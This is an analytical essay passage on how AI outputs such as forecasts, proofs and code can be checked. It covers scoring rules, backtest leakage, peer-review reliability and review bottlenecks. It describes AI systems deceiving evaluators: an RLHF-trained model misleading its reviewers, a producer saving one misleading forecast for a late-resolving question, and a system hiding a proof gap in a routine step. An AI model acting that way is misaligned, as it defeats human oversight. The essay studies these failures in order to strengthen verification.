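The usual formula is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If q is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is (q − y)². A forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Answering 50% to everything gets a penalty of 0.25 each time.

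If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q = p. When the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast, 0.25 for a forecast of 90% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. A scoring rule with this property is called *strictly proper*.

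Without squaring the error, the rule would reward exaggeration. If the penalty were simply the distance between q and y, the honest forecast of 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% would receive only 0.30. Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, and the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

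Average Brier scores can still mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only guesses at the coin flips averages about 0.125. Another, with no special insight into the rare events, reduces the coin-flip penalty from 0.25 to 0.15 and averages about 0.1. The second has the better score, but someone who wants warning of disasters should prefer the first.

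Many evaluations also report *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Paleka and colleagues show the weakness of this measure with an election for pope among 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others is more informative but worse calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecast (0.0085) above the first (0.0099).

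### Why a record takes so long to build

Imagine two AI forecasters answering the same questions, one with an average penalty 0.02 lower than the other's. By the formula above, 0.02 is the cost of being about 14 percentage points off on every question, so the difference matters. On any one question, luck hides it. If the difference between their penalties has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question, its average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.2/√n. For a measured difference of 0.02 to be distinguishable from zero with 95% confidence, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, which gives

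n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384

Even a test with 384 questions would detect a true difference of 0.02 only about half the time, because the measured average is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 785 questions, and detecting a difference half as large equally often takes four times as many.

For questions about next month, this is just a lot of work. A platform could ask all 384 ten-year questions at once, but the results would arrive long after the developer had replaced the AI system they describe. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts in the subjects did about as well overall as *superforecasters*,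 people with proven records of accurate forecasting. But if the spread is again 0.2, 38 questions can reliably reveal only differences well above 0.06, and they can't show who is better at forecasting the distant risks.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but a recession or an election can decide dozens of them at once. If the differences in penalty on any two questions have correlation ρ, n questions give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the 384 questions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and adding more questions could not raise that number above 20.

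Correlated questions also reward gambling when forecasters are trying to finish first. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it only makes honesty the best way to lower the expected penalty. Suppose 100 questions all depend on who wins an election, and both candidates are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets a penalty of 0.25 per question whoever wins. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question with 0% or 100%, which gives a penalty of 0 per question if the pick is right and 1 if it is wrong. The gambler's expected penalty is higher, at 0.5, but if ten gamblers pick at random, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them beats the honest forecaster.

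Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. They don't know whether AI forecasters do anything similar, but developers who keep whichever system tops a leaderboard will tend to pick lucky, overconfident ones. Testing over several separate periods makes this less likely.

### Where AI forecasters stand

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasters on a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions, none of which has a known answer when forecasters submit their predictions. *Dataset questions* come from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and *market questions* come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. Superforecasters and members of the general public also made forecasts on 200 of the questions.

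In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

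The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with AI systems answering new questions today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

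Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters can see the market's current price. Paleka and colleagues think an AI system that matches a human crowd may have copied it. Dominus (2026), writing under a pseudonym, compared ForecastBench entrants with the prices they were given. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, so an entrant could have beaten most of the field by repeating it. None clearly beat the price after allowing for the number of comparisons. Market prices are often good forecasts, so these results don't show that the AI systems are bad at forecasting.

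Metaculus asks AI systems, or bots, and human forecasters the same questions, and hides the human forecasts from the bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten of the platform's professional forecasters, the Pros, answered 99 of these. Metaculus used the other questions to choose the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecast with that of the Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season, where a score of zero would mean that the two teams were equally accurate.

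| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be luck. It is less clear whether any gap between bots and pros remains, because the 95% interval for spring, −4.87 to 2.37, includes zero. With the same spread, Metaculus would have needed about 830 shared questions, instead of 99, to distinguish a gap of 1.25 from zero. The best individual pros were still ahead of the best individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer.

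Bots have done better against a wider field. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup covers four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

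Some developers point to profits, which are at least hard to earn by copying the market. One of the people behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and results like this get attention because they are exceptional.

All these results come from short-term forecasts on an odd mix of subjects. About half of the ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulated came from one database of armed conflicts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. Success on such questions is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that an AI can predict, say, the effects of a new tax.

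### Tests on past events

To find out right away whether a change to a forecasting system helped, developers usually run a *backtest*, in which the system forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened. They can rerun the same questions with different instructions as often as they like. But the answers already exist when the system makes its forecasts, so they can leak into those forecasts.

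The choice of questions can reveal their answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If that question appears in a 2025 test that includes only resolved questions, a forecaster can deduce that the answer is no, because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, required no real forecasting for reasons like this.

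Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On yes-or-no questions from that dataset, even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy by exploiting such patterns.

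Search engines can also leak later information, even when a search is restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to the first nine months of 2024, and it returned a page mentioning the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Correctly dated pages can also give hints, because today's search engine ranks them using what people later found important. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

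Finally, the model may have read about the outcome in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows how much even a slight leak can improve a forecast's score. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from where it would otherwise have been to the outcome. The error shrinks to 1 − w of its former size, and the Brier penalty, which is the squared error, shrinks to (1 − w)² of its former size. For example, a leak-free forecast of 40% for an event that happened has a penalty of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, removes three quarters of that penalty, leaving 0.09.

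Developers usually look for such leaks by comparing scores before and after a model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tried this on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after the cutoff, so no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still failed the test. A model knows more about the months close to its cutoff, so it does better on earlier questions even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

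Measuring leakage requires outside information. One method is to look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at a known cutoff, since without leakage errors should rise gradually. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious. Some backtests may therefore be sound, but we can't tell which from their scores alone.

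### Training on resolved questions

Resolved questions can also be used to train models, with the Brier score as the reward. One outcome is a very noisy signal of whether a probability was right, but training can work despite random noise. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on questions from a prediction market. They reported that it matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was much better calibrated. In a trading simulation, they estimated a return of more than 10% on its bets.

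It is hard to tell how much such training contributes to the best current results. In July 2026, three Torchcast entries held the top places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. These entries combine Torchcast's own trained models with commercial ones. But the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the results of Cassi's system mainly to how it searches for information and combines several models.

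Answers can also leak between questions during training. A model that learns who won an election can use that answer on a later training question about who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then practises only short-range forecasts. Questions that won't resolve for ten years provide no reward.

### Substitutes for waiting

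Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. If an AI system gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. A trader could sell the system a promise to pay $1 if the first candidate wins and another to pay $1 if the second wins, for 60 cents each. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency, and found that more consistent AI forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

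That correlation helps in comparing careless producers, but it does not protect against a producer that reasons consistently from a false premise. A gambler who assumes one election winner and derives every other answer from that assumption can pass every consistency check, so the user still has to trust the producer's assumptions about the world.

Another substitute is to score forecasters by how well they predict one another. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, each forecaster tries to predict the median forecast of another capable group. If the others are working hard to find the truth, a forecaster's best guess at their answer is the forecaster's own best guess at the truth. The method can therefore score answers to questions that no event will ever settle, such as how many deaths a policy prevented. But a forecaster who knows that the others share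 a mistake scores better by repeating it than by correcting it. The user has to trust that the group is well informed and that its members expect one another to be honest.

Markets can also settle without an outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market in which forecasters report in turn and each sees the earlier reports. After every report, the market may close at random, and the final forecast then stands in for the outcome when paying nearly everyone else. They use a logarithmic rule, but the Brier score shows why it can work. Let r be the final forecast. If its author is honest and has all of my information plus some more, I should expect r to equal my own estimate p on average, since otherwise I would already have changed my estimate. My expected penalty for reporting q is then

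(q − p)² + the variance of r

This is lowest when q = p, just as with a real outcome. A forecaster who believes the others are honest therefore does best by reporting honestly. But if everyone expects the final forecast to be 50% regardless of the evidence, each forecaster does best by reporting 50%. Copies of one AI model could settle on such a number without communicating, because their shared training tends to make them guess alike. The mechanism replaces trust in one forecaster with trust that the forecasters haven't coordinated, deliberately or otherwise.

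### Conditions that never occur

People often want to know what would happen if they took some action, but a forecast of this can be scored only if they take it. For example, if a city doesn't cut its police budget, nobody can check a forecast of what next year's crime rate would be with the cut, and a prediction market refunds the bets on it.

A producer can exploit this. Suppose a treatment programme has a 70% chance of success under plan A and 50% under plan B, but an AI system favours B and reports 40% for A and 50% for B. The managers choose B, the forecast for B scores as an honest one, and the false forecast for A is never tested. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that choosing at random can restore the incentive to forecast honestly, provided that every option has some chance of selection. If the managers choose the apparently worse plan 5% of the time and multiply the penalty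 on its forecast by 20 when they do, the average penalty for a false forecast is the same as if they always chose that plan. The drawback is that they must sometimes knowingly choose the plan that looks worse.

A correct conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy will probably be bad after its victory too, but this doesn't mean that voting for the party harms the economy. To study whether AI systems can tell cause from correlation, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with a single change. They can then compare an AI system's forecast of the change's effect with what happens in both versions. Skill in a game may not carry over to real economies,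 so using this test to judge forecasts about them requires trust in the simulation.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that p stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. A trusted forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 20% after a published forecast of 0%, and rises steadily to 80% after a forecast of 100%. In symbols, p = 0.2 + 0.6q, and the expected penalty becomes

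0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q²

The only accurate forecast is 50%, because it produces a 50% chance of failure, but it also has the highest expected penalty, 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% each have an expected penalty of only 0.20, so a producer that optimises only its score would publish either one. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) proves that the best-scoring forecast is generally inaccurate when forecasts influence events. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast close to an accurate one. The paper shows that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes.

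Keeping a forecast secret until the event prevents it from influencing the outcome, but then nobody can act on it. A compromise is to publish some forecasts and score only a random selection of unpublished ones. This tests skill when forecasts can't affect outcomes, so the user has to trust that the producer behaves the same way when forecasts can affect outcomes.

### Disputed resolutions

A forecaster's score depends on the recorded answer, which can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial rulings, and that automatic resolution with an AI search tool had an error rate of 1% to 5% in their earlier work. If an event has a 1% chance of happening and 3% of answers are recorded backwards, the recorded answer will be "yes" 3.9% of the time. The best-scoring forecast is then 3.9%, nearly four times the true chance.

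The wording of a question can affect a forecast's score more than the forecaster's mistakes do. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts, the Brier penalty for that forecast is 0.9025. If the question requires the Clay Institute to have awarded the prize, which it can't do before 2028, the penalty is 0.0025. A producer that writes its own questions, or supplies the evidence for resolving them, can therefore improve its score without forecasting better.

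### Accurate until it matters

An adversarial producer can answer short-term questions honestly for years and save its one misleading forecast for a question that will be resolved only after the decision that depends on it. For example, a government might ask an AI system with an average penalty of 0.15 over 1,000 questions whether a planned dam would survive for 20 years, and build the dam because the system says it would. Even if that answer later receives the maximum penalty of 1, the average rises only to 0.151. The government could not have foreseen the misleading forecast from the 1,000 earlier results, because the system was accurate on those questions.

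An AI making forecasts can tell which ones will be checked soon, because the resolution date is part of the question. In Freivalds's test, by contrast, the producer can't tell which errors the coin flips will expose. Mixing important questions with trivial ones doesn't hide which ones resolve late. Even an AI with no intention to deceive could be less reliable on late-resolving questions, because training and selection have acted only on questions that resolved soon enough to score.

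The government can ask for forecasts of events that will happen before it has to decide, such as how much a test section of the dam will move under load. If these forecasts fail, it has a reason to distrust the long forecast, and if they succeed, they support the engineering model behind it. That support depends on the long forecast following from the model, which an engineer can check without waiting 20 years. The government can also build the dam in stages, so that some of the evidence arrives while it can still stop. Many decisions, such as releasing a new organism into the wild, can't be taken in stages or reversed, and for those a good record on short-term forecasts may be the least relevant evidence available.

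## Judgement by human experts

A government that can't wait 20 years to see whether a dam holds will probably ask engineers to read the design. Courts, hospitals and journals also ask experts when no procedure can settle a question in time. The experts are given a question ("is this design safe?"), a standard such as a building code, and a deadline. They read what the producer has submitted and give a verdict.

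The user has to trust that the experts know the subject, read carefully, and judge the work only on its merits. Two experts can also reach opposite verdicts on the same work.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, measured how often expert reviewers disagree by sending 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. Both committees accepted 99 of them, only one committee accepted 203, and neither accepted the other 580.

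The 77% agreement that Leike cited comes from two committees reviewing the same papers, and most of it is agreement on papers that both rejected. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. If the committees had accepted papers at random, that rejection rate would have been 77%, so the reviewers did better than chance. They agreed least about the best work. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

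An earlier experiment at the 2014 conference gave similar results, with split decisions on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. After correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, they estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions peculiar to one reviewer. Papers with higher scores were cited more among the rejected papers, but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the conference was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, though, so they are weak evidence of how well reviewers catch errors.

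Nor does agreement prove accuracy, they add, since two committees that chose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly.

### Facts and standards

If two doctors disagree about whether a treatment will add two months to a patient's life, at least one of them is wrong, but they can agree that it will and still disagree, without either being wrong, about whether the extra time is worth the nausea.

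The NeurIPS figures include both types of disagreement, but most of it seems to have been about standards. Many papers were borderline, and if we count a near miss and a narrow acceptance as agreement, the share of split decisions falls from 23% to 16%. Of the 203 papers with split decisions, the organisers rejected four because of a flaw they considered fatal, and in two more the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Reviewers may have disagreed about smaller errors in the rest. But even co-authors, who presumably knew what was in the papers they had written together, disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked them.

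More evidence can settle a disagreement about facts, but not one about standards. Somebody has to choose the standard, preferably before anyone sees the work. For example, engineers can check whether an AI system's bridge design has a one in a million chance of collapse each year, but the people who will use the bridge, or their government, should decide whether that risk is low enough.

### Training for approval

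Experts are fairly good at catching careless mistakes, which often resemble mistakes they have seen before. Training an AI system on human approval changes which mistakes experts see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model supplying the ratings in their place.

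The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each evaluator judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

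| Task, and what training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

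The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and arguments that no longer contained contradictions. Their wrong programs were harder to read, which made the students rely on their own tests, and some of these programs passed every test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled evaluators far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused most of the harm.

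The models were small even for 2024, and no evaluator had more than ten minutes, so these figures don't show that specialists with a week would do as badly. But selecting for approval was enough to produce a deceptive model, even though no one had tried to build one.

### Persuasion by current models

Later work suggests why approval can be easy to earn. In 2025 and 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had members of the public discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a person (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point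 scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further.

In another of their experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had made things up. Training that rewards a model for approval would therefore tend to reward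 it for making more claims, whether or not they are true.

None of this shows that an AI could talk a mathematician into accepting a false proof. The participants weren't experts, and the policy questions had no answer key, so someone who changed their mind hadn't necessarily made a mistake. They talked for about 14 minutes and had no duty to check anything. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after several months. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 among those who knew more.

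The result applies more directly to reviewers working under similar conditions, such as a manager with fifteen minutes to question an AI system about its plan. Hearing a second model argue the other side might help, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models are less persuasive when they argue against what they believe. This does not protect the reviewer when the model's belief is wrong.

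### First Proof

Mathematicians who referee a proof have a much better chance of judging it correctly, because they know the subject, the question is mostly factual, and they can check the argument line by line. *First Proof* (2026) began testing AI systems this way in February, with ten questions from its organisers' own research. The organisers had not published their answers, so no model could have been trained on them.

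That round had no formal grading. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI announced on experts' advice that six proofs from its unreleased models were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one.

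For the next round, in June, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten new questions and recruited 30 referees. They replaced each system's name with that of a random animal and gave every solution to two or three specialists, who graded it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

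Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor had to ask whether they would trust a competent colleague's correction without checking it. If so, the error was minor. A correct and comprehensible proof couldn't receive a grade below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Both rules limit how much a referee's taste can affect the verdict.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems received one of the top two grades. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with nine authors from the team behind one of the systems, points out that this is the combined result of all four, not any one system's score. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's score at "six or seven".

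The referees repeatedly caught AI solutions that worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and then passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes with the remark that it followed from "standard arguments". They also caught solutions that cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives us reason to expect such gaps from models trained to please readers, although we can't tell from the referees' reports whether training was the cause.

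The October round added a penalty for wrong answers. Solutions received a score between −1 and 1, an unanswered question scored zero, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, it would pay to submit an answer only when it was more likely right than wrong. *From Solvers to Research* notes that this makes the burden of reading a bad proof part of the test. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results:

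| System | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (an academic team's system that uses models from several companies) | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (from Anthropic) | 3, with five problems left unanswered |
| Humanize (built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model) | 0 |

Siege answered five of the ten problems and got three right, while GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. Siege's caution therefore didn't make its answers more reliable than Astra's, but it left the referees with five fewer answers to read.

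First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that the October referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This made it easier to see what had improved. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were correct, for example, but only four of the ten had adequate citations.

A pass in First Proof means that two or three specialists looked for a serious gap in a short proof and didn't find one. That is good evidence, probably better than most published mathematics gets. But the organisers chose problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages. Referees would find it much harder to check something like OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper with the same care, and mathematicians have struggled to read that paper. The project has also accepted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests, but it publishes the solutions and the referees' reports, so anyone who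 suspects a lenient verdict can check them.

### Asking the people who know the answer

Checking a proof tests only whether it is correct, but research also involves deciding what to try and recognising whether the results answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) wanted to test these abilities too in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They object to the usual method, submitting AI-written papers to blind peer review, because reviewers have too much to read and their verdicts are partly random. The NeurIPS experiments support the claim that verdicts are partly random.

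One study gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results because the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions.

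The authors had spent far longer on the problem than any referee would, so they were unlikely to mistake a polished report for an answer. But they also had a stake in the verdict, since someone who has worked on one approach for months may undervalue a different one, and "substantial progress" is open to interpretation. With only two papers, a single generous grader could have changed the result from none accepted to half. Still, the split between engineering and research matters when choosing a check, because a test of whether the experiments ran would have passed both projects.

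This method also can't grade work on questions that nobody has answered yet, which is the work people most want from an AI researcher.

### More work than people can read

Leike's case for checking AI research relied partly on reviewing taking far less effort than writing. In First Proof, reviewing was the more expensive step. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in October cost $36 in total, or $3.60 each. Thirty experts spent two days grading at most 45 solutions from the five systems, an average of more than a day of a specialist's time per solution.

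Companies that use AI to write software can produce code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed a firm that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, but the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 200 afterwards. The number that people reviewed rose by about half, from 89 to 136, while the number that nobody reviewed rose almost sixfold, from 11 to 64.

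The share of changes that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the firm began approving some changes automatically after only an AI review. Changes written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. AI-written changes were accepted about as often as others, but acceptance means only that a change got through a process that had become less strict.

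*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

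In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of having AI do a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience. As the gap widens, human checking becomes the scarce resource, and competition gives firms a growing incentive to release unchecked work.

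In their account, the shortage can also make itself worse. Murray explains in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that people learn to judge work by first doing it as juniors, and AI is taking over junior work. Catalini and his co-authors call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut" and caution that two systems with the same assumptions can make the same mistakes.

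The firm that He and colleagues studied behaved much as the model predicts. But the model's main assumption, that verification stays expensive, holds only for some kinds of output, and it didn't hold for the Equational Theories Project, where Lean checked the proofs. Verification is scarcest where no formal proof exists and somebody has to read the whole output.

### Blinding, panels, time and evidence

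*Blinding*, or hiding who produced the work, stops reviewers from favouring a famous laboratory or marking down work because a machine produced it. It doesn't protect them from persuasive writing, which they still have to read. Wen and colleagues' evaluators didn't know which model they were judging, and the trained model still misled them. Blinding also doesn't make reviewers agree. NeurIPS hid authors' names in 2021, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if a different committee had reviewed the submissions.

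*Independent panels* help when reviewers don't share the same errors. By Cortes and Lawrence's estimates, scores from two single reviewers should have a correlation of 0.5, and averages from two panels of three should reach about 0.75. But the correlation between the 2014 committees was 0.55, so reviewers apparently had more in common with others on their own committee than with those on the other. Discussion doesn't seem to raise the correlation much. In 2021, it was 0.575 before the reviewers conferred and heard from the authors, and 0.586 afterwards.

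A panel can accept wrong answers more often than a single reviewer when the AI has been trained to win approval. Suppose three reviewers vote independently, and each accepts a wrong answer 41% of the time, the rate before training in the first row of Wen and colleagues' results. A majority then accepts it 37% of the time. At the rate after training, 65%, a majority accepts it 72% of the time. Requiring all three to agree lowers this to 28%, but it also rejects more correct answers. As a compromise, *RMA* (2026), which describes an AI system for mathematics, lets the experts' verdict stand in its own evaluation on the February problems only if they all agree, and otherwise records the result as "inconclusive".

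More time probably helps a lot when the error is detectable. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could evidently answer the questions correctly. Wen and colleagues didn't test how much a longer limit would have helped their evaluators. But reviewers are short of time, and a firm that doubles the time per review has to double its reviewers or halve the share of work they read.

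The easiest improvement may be to ask for evidence that a reviewer can look up, such as an exact theorem number or the page a quotation comes from. A reviewer can look up a citation in a few minutes and see whether the paper contains the claimed result. One of the faults First Proof's referees found was citing papers for results they did not contain. Looking up a quotation won't reveal whether the producer left out others that didn't suit it.

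Checking all 37 claims from one of Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, at two minutes each, would take over an hour. A reviewer could check five at random, chosen after the producer has committed to all 37. If seven of the 37 are false, the sample has a 67% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling therefore works well against a producer that is often wrong, but it has only a 14% chance of catching a single false claim on which everything depends. Limiting the output's length also helps, because it leaves fewer claims to check.

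A proof usually fails at one step, so checking a random sample of steps is a poor way to find the error. Given what First Proof's referees saw, a reviewer with one hour should probably start with the step that matters most and has the shortest explanation. An AI that knew reviewers did this could explain the hard step at length and hide the gap in a routine calculation.

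## Judgement by other AI models

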